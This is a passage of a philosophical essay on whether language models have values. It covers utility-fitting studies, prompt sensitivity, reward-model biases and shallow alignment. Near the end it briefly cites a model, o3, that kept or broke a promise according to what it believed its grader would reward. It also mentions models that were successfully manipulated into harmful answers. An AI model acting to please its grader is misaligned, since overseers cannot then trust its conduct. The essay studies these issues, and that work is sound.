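The explanation by pure habit may even be simpler than the sensible one. Every explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, and the habit explanation adds only a reward of zero for everything. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People's biases are intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separated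 what they wanted from this distortion would have to include all such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the twin and the habit explanation for any reasonable programming language, though they admit that what counts as reasonable is an open question. They only conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is more complex. But the twin alone is enough to show that we can't determine what somebody wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

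Asking her what she values would not settle the question, because her answer is part of her behavior and so already included in her policy. The anti-rational planner would produce the same sincere-sounding answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments about their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

Looking inside Alice's head might reveal more about what she wants. In another example, she is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her very strong hand, but he has been betting confidently. She stays in. If she wants money, she has probably worked out the odds from the cards. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win a big pot, she has probably judged from his manner that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Someone who could read the procedure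 in Alice's brain might see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour. They would first have to know what the relevant brain states stood for, and they would need some reason to treat the procedure as an attempt to get what she wanted.

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. There could still be a fact about what the reporter wants, but their result implies that her behaviour, even together with a preference for simple explanations, doesn't determine it.

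### Limits on computation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that better assumptions about the planner could solve the problem. People have limited time, memory and attention, and on a resource-rational account, many of their apparent mistakes come from using these resources well. Someone who acts from habit saves the effort of planning, and someone who overestimates the risk of dramatic accidents may be relying on the few examples she can quickly recall. An observer who expects such mistakes can infer what a person was trying to do even when her plan fails.

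Limits on time and memory make some planners much more plausible than others, but they don't rule out the anti-rational one. Picking the worst option every time would take the reporter as much time and memory as picking the best, because she would have to compare her options just as carefully. Excluding the anti-rational planner requires the further assumption that she uses her resources to get what she wants rather than to avoid it.

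That is a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge its appeal, saying that it tries to make sense of people as rational while forgiving their mistakes. We could also hardly attribute aims to people without assuming that their acts generally serve those aims. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about a related proposal, which would count a bias as rational if it suited our ancestors' environments. They think it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

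Even if we grant the assumption, it doesn't always lead us to the better part of a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. Huck deliberated at length before he decided to turn Jim in, but he lied to the slave hunters within moments. An observer following this rule would probably conclude that Huck valued Miss Watson's property and that sympathy led him into a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that they are interested in what Huck would do if he were more thoughtful and better informed, and that he would then see that nobody can own Jim. Perhaps he would, but the observer can predict this only by deciding which of Huck's beliefs are mistaken, and she can't learn that from his behaviour or the limits of his brain.

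## Values, utilities and biases in language models

Like Huck's observer, researchers who want to know what a language model values can't tell its aims from its mistakes by its behaviour alone. If a model consistently favours citizens of one country over those of another, some researchers conclude that it has a value system. Others think it learned a bias from its training text, or that the pattern comes from how researchers asked the questions.

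A utility function can represent any consistent preferences, whatever lies behind them, so it is compatible with either of the first two explanations. The grader who is proud of marking black students down could have preferences that fit one. Evidence that a model's choices fit a utility function therefore doesn't show whether the model values anything.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The best-known evidence for value systems comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers, and repeated each question with the options reversed.

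A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x's utility is one unit higher than y's and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If the utilities are equal, it should choose x half the time.

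A model that chose at random would have cyclic preferences, like the stamp collector's, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%. As models got larger, the formula also predicted their choices more accurately, and they came closer to ranking gambles by expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict more than forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which of a museum's paintings the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows some consistency between the models' forced choices and their open answers, although neither had consequences.

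They then trained a simple statistical tool called a linear probe to predict utilities from a model's internal activity. In large models, the probe did almost as well as fitting a separate utility to each outcome. The information is therefore in the model, but a probe can't show that the model uses it to choose. The activity might instead represent how good most people would think an outcome is. Researchers could investigate by altering the activity and checking whether the model's choices change.

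Mazeika and colleagues argue that these preferences are more than training bias because utilities have "far more structure than simple biases". They are right that a collection of unrelated quirks would produce more cycles in preferences. But a single bias can also be highly structured, since someone who is prejudiced about accents and ranks them all from best to worst has transitive preferences.

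The researchers' own method gives another reason for caution. They had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, play various American politicians and computed utilities for each role. The model can't hold all the politicians' conflicting values at once, so a set of utilities may belong to a role rather than to the model. A model's usual manner as a helpful assistant could be one more role.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 teaching scenarios and gave the model all 10,296 possible pairs ten times each. Its preferences were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of them. But many of the comparisons were easy, because for each teaching principle he had written one scenario that followed it, one neutral scenario and one that violated it. A model could rank these consistently just by knowing what teachers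 approve of.

GPT-5.1's knowledge of what experts approve of can't explain its answers where the experts disagreed. Autenrieth also surveyed specialists in education and related fields. In the final round, only 5.9% of them, or one in 17, preferred an AI system that gives pupils emotional support itself over one that refers them to a person. The rest were evenly split between referral and doing both. GPT-5.1 nevertheless gave emotional responsiveness priority. It may have learned this from raters who liked warm answers. One model's answers on one subject are limited evidence either way.

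### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that a model's apparent preferences often depend on how researchers ask about them. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer in words instead of a number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

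In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect of any change the researchers tried. This instability differs from the kind caused by reordering the possible answers, which gives nobody a reason to change their view. A person who has to give reasons may notice something she had missed and change her mind, and her values may lead her to do so.

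The sharpest disagreement concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve for each country in which N lives have a utility of

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth as much as N American lives when

N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

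With this formula, a slight preference can produce an alarming exchange rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is only 0.2, so the model hardly responds to how many lives are at stake, and that b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Then N is about 10. But if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues say that their curves often fit very well, but a curve can fit well even when a is low.

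Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such answers largely reflect the question's format rather than stable preferences.

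This is a good explanation if GPT-4o is indifferent and has some arbitrary way of breaking ties. But it may also have simply learned to answer "No preference". Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny favouring any country if asked outright. An employer can sincerely say that he has no preference between applicants of different races and still favour one race whenever he has to choose.

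A better test would keep the neutral option and vary the numbers, as with the graduate's pay rise. If GPT-4o is indifferent between one Japanese life and one American life, it should prefer two American lives to one Japanese life. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to rank the two rather than expressing indifference. If it chooses the one Japanese life, it has the preference that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to it, and the lack of a neutral option doesn't explain their result.

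Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared language models' short answers with their long ones. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman called Emma should disclose her health status, which goes with honesty and courage, or keep it to herself, which goes with privacy and independence. To rate each of 301 values, they treated the values on each side as a team in a game, and a value gained points when the model chose its side. They then asked the same models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values the models preferred most.

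The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, and rankings from lists of five arguments matched poorly with those from longer lists. These results are a reason to be cautious about using multiple-choice tests to predict what a model will write at length. They don't contradict the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because Nair and Wang tested small models, and coherence in the earlier study grew with model size. Choosing an action is also a different task from ordering arguments. For example, someone may decide to disclose her illness and still rank the argument for privacy first.

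*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) takes the more radical view that prompting and evaluation help create the values they seem to measure. This would explain why GPT-4o ranks countries only when required to. The view is less convincing for tendencies that persist across many different prompts, at least one of which researchers have traced to an early stage of training.

### Preferences that come from pretraining

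Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Many then train it to give answers people like, using a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers as human raters would. They usually build the reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how ten reward models, each based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored possible answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

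The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based models did so for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. One developer had trained a reward model on each base using the same human ratings. The Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

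Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the original Gemma and Llama models, before training to follow instructions. They also trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data, and the difference persisted. Because the data were identical, the human raters can't be the source of the difference. The reward models are biased measures of what those raters prefer, because their scores depend partly on which text prediction model the developer started from.

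It is less clear that Gemma itself values love. Before further training, a model like Gemma only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and it may give "love" a high probability because people often write it in such places. Christian and colleagues show that one can describe the difference between two models as a reward. Leaving aside a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the question, the reward for an answer is

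r = ln(probability in the second model / probability in the first).

If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gave it 0.4, the reward for "Freedom" would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Training Gemma on rewards like this would produce a model that answered like Llama. A version of this reward that gives less weight to very unlikely words was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model. But the formula works for almost any two models, whatever makes them differ, so it supports only the claim that they differ as if a reward had changed one into the other.

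Smart and colleagues raise a related doubt about the fitted utilities. They ask whether it is surprising that models behave as utility theory predicts, when developers train them by methods that assume it. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its rankings can't contain cycles. Training a language model on those scores might remove cycles from its choices too. But the scores rank answers to users, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked about parrots and property rights, so the explanation also requires the consistency to spread from one to the other.

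To test this, researchers could take pretrained models of several sizes and make three copies of each. They would train one copy only on examples of good answers, another on ordinary human preferences, and the third on deliberately cyclic preferences. They would then give all the copies and the untouched originals the same choices between outcomes. If Smart and colleagues are right, the copies trained on ordinary preferences should be much more coherent than the rest. If the large originals are as coherent as those copies, the explanation must lie in pretraining.

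Nair and Wang found that their models became modestly more consistent after developers had trained them to behave as people wanted. The Mistral model, which had learned only from examples of following instructions, was among the least consistent. This is weak evidence that the training made the models more coherent, because they differed in many other ways. Even strong evidence would only show where the coherence came from, not whether it expresses values.

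### Comparing models with people

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both the models and the people on ten basic values from a standard psychological theory, including tradition, achievement and self-direction. The models clustered at the edge of the human range or beyond it. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country.

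Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, which they define as a "latent and stable preference structure" in a model's subjective judgments across contexts. By this definition, any bias that is stable enough is a value, including the proud grader's prejudice. Their answer to the question in their title therefore depends heavily on how they define values.

They also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. This compares many answers from one model with single answers from many people. If one person filled in the survey thousands of times, her answers would presumably vary less than those of her country's people. The distance between the models' average answers and every country's average is more informative, and it accounts for about 92% of the gap.

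Survey answers may also differ from conduct. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave six models and 100 American crowdworkers 30 ordinary tasks, such as buying a fruit basket or working out a restaurant bill, without asking about their values. They ran each task 100 times on each model. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the tasks. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy the fruit from a farmers' market, which most of the models rarely did. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the people averaged nearly 20%.

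This design is closer to how people use assistants, but it makes the reasons for a choice harder to identify. A low tip could reflect thrift, a habit of using small round numbers, or ignorance of American customs. The researchers chose tasks they expected to bring out particular values, so the link between a tip and a financial priority is partly their assumption.

### Dispositions without deliberation

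In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière calls current alignment shallow because he thinks training doesn't give models what they need to handle conflicts between norms. Developers commonly try to instil norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They reward a model for good responses to many sample requests, and the model learns to respond similarly to similar requests. If an unfamiliar request sets helpfulness against harmlessness, Millière argues, the outcome depends on which tendency the wording triggers more strongly.

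People often rely on quick reactions too, but they can stop and think. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and could prevent an accident on the way can recognise both duties, judge that preventing the accident matters more, and break the promise. For Millière, deliberation of this kind has at least four requirements:

- detecting conflicts between norms reliably, even in new situations;
- judging accurately how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation;
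- resolving the conflict on principle, by weighing the considerations explicitly;
- acting on the result.

He draws partly on research into how training changes a model. Preference training seems mainly to affect the first few words of replies to sensitive requests, and a little further training can undo it, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. He also considers models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 sometimes included a safety concern, but the model still gave the harmful answer, which fails the last requirement. OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o on one standard test, but 28% of the attempts against it still succeeded.

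One objection is that con artists manipulate people in the same way. Millière answers that people usually fail when they are rushed, tired or upset, and that training makes them better at noticing the conflict, whereas models fail even without these pressures. His reply is reasonable, but his evidence concerns models from late 2024 and early 2025. He considers it promising that OpenAI taught o1 to reason about written safety rules, but says this did not solve the problem, since people could still manipulate o1.

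Millière's argument is stronger as a criticism of how models handle conflicts than as a reason to deny that they value anything. Many people who value honesty are bad at weighing it against kindness. Huck deliberated carefully and decided to turn Jim in, but on Arpaly's reading he then responded to a better reason without deliberating. Millière doesn't claim that models value nothing. He defines alignment by behaviour to avoid having to decide what it would take for a machine to have moral values.

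### Valuing as a role

Functional accounts, including the most widely held theory of desire, identify a mental state by what it does. A 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, quoted by Smart and colleagues, gives a very simple account of this kind, treating a model's values as "operational priorities that influence how the system navigates its possible space of outputs". Models certainly have values in this sense. But the definition also covers a tendency to use American spelling, which nobody would call a value.

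A more demanding account requires the priority to be stable and to respond to the right reasons. The argument for it starts from how we judge people. We conclude that the reporter values keeping her word from what she does, what she notices and what would change her mind, without examining her brain. If a model's conduct showed the same pattern across a wide enough range of situations, anyone who denied that it valued anything would have to say what was missing. Saying that the model learned the pattern in training wouldn't be enough, because the reporter learned hers from her parents.

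Suppose her newspaper uses a language model as an assistant and tells it the source's name in confidence. In one version of the assistant, confidentiality plays the role of a value. Another version has only learned to refuse requests for names.

| Change in the situation | Confidentiality as a value | A learned refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher offers the paper more money for the name | Refuses | Refuses |
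| The source releases the paper from its promise | Gives the name | Refuses |
| Someone asks for details that would identify him | Refuses | Gives the details |
| The source speaks an unfamiliar dialect | Refuses | Refuses |

The two assistants differ only in the middle rows, because only the first responds to what the promise was for. Mazeika and colleagues' method could assign both the same utilities if the list of outcomes included no releases and no indirect questions. The method records how a model ranks the outcomes it is shown, but not which facts would change the ranking.

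An assistant could pass all these tests for the wrong reason. The version of o3 that kept or broke its promise was also responding to a consideration, namely what it believed its grader would reward. Researchers would therefore also have to vary what the assistant believes about its grader. On the demanding account, the assistant values confidentiality only if it keeps protecting the source when it expects a lower score for doing so.

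On Scheffler's account, valuing includes being open to feelings such as disappointment and regret, so even this assistant would lack something. A functionalist can reply that regret matters only for its effects, such as keeping a person's attention on the harm and making her try to repair it. If the assistant accidentally revealed the name, it might warn the source, tell the editor and handle the next request more carefully, all without being asked. Someone who thinks regret must also feel like something would still deny that the assistant valued the man's safety. An apology alone would be poor evidence for either side, since a model can learn from its training text when people usually apologise.
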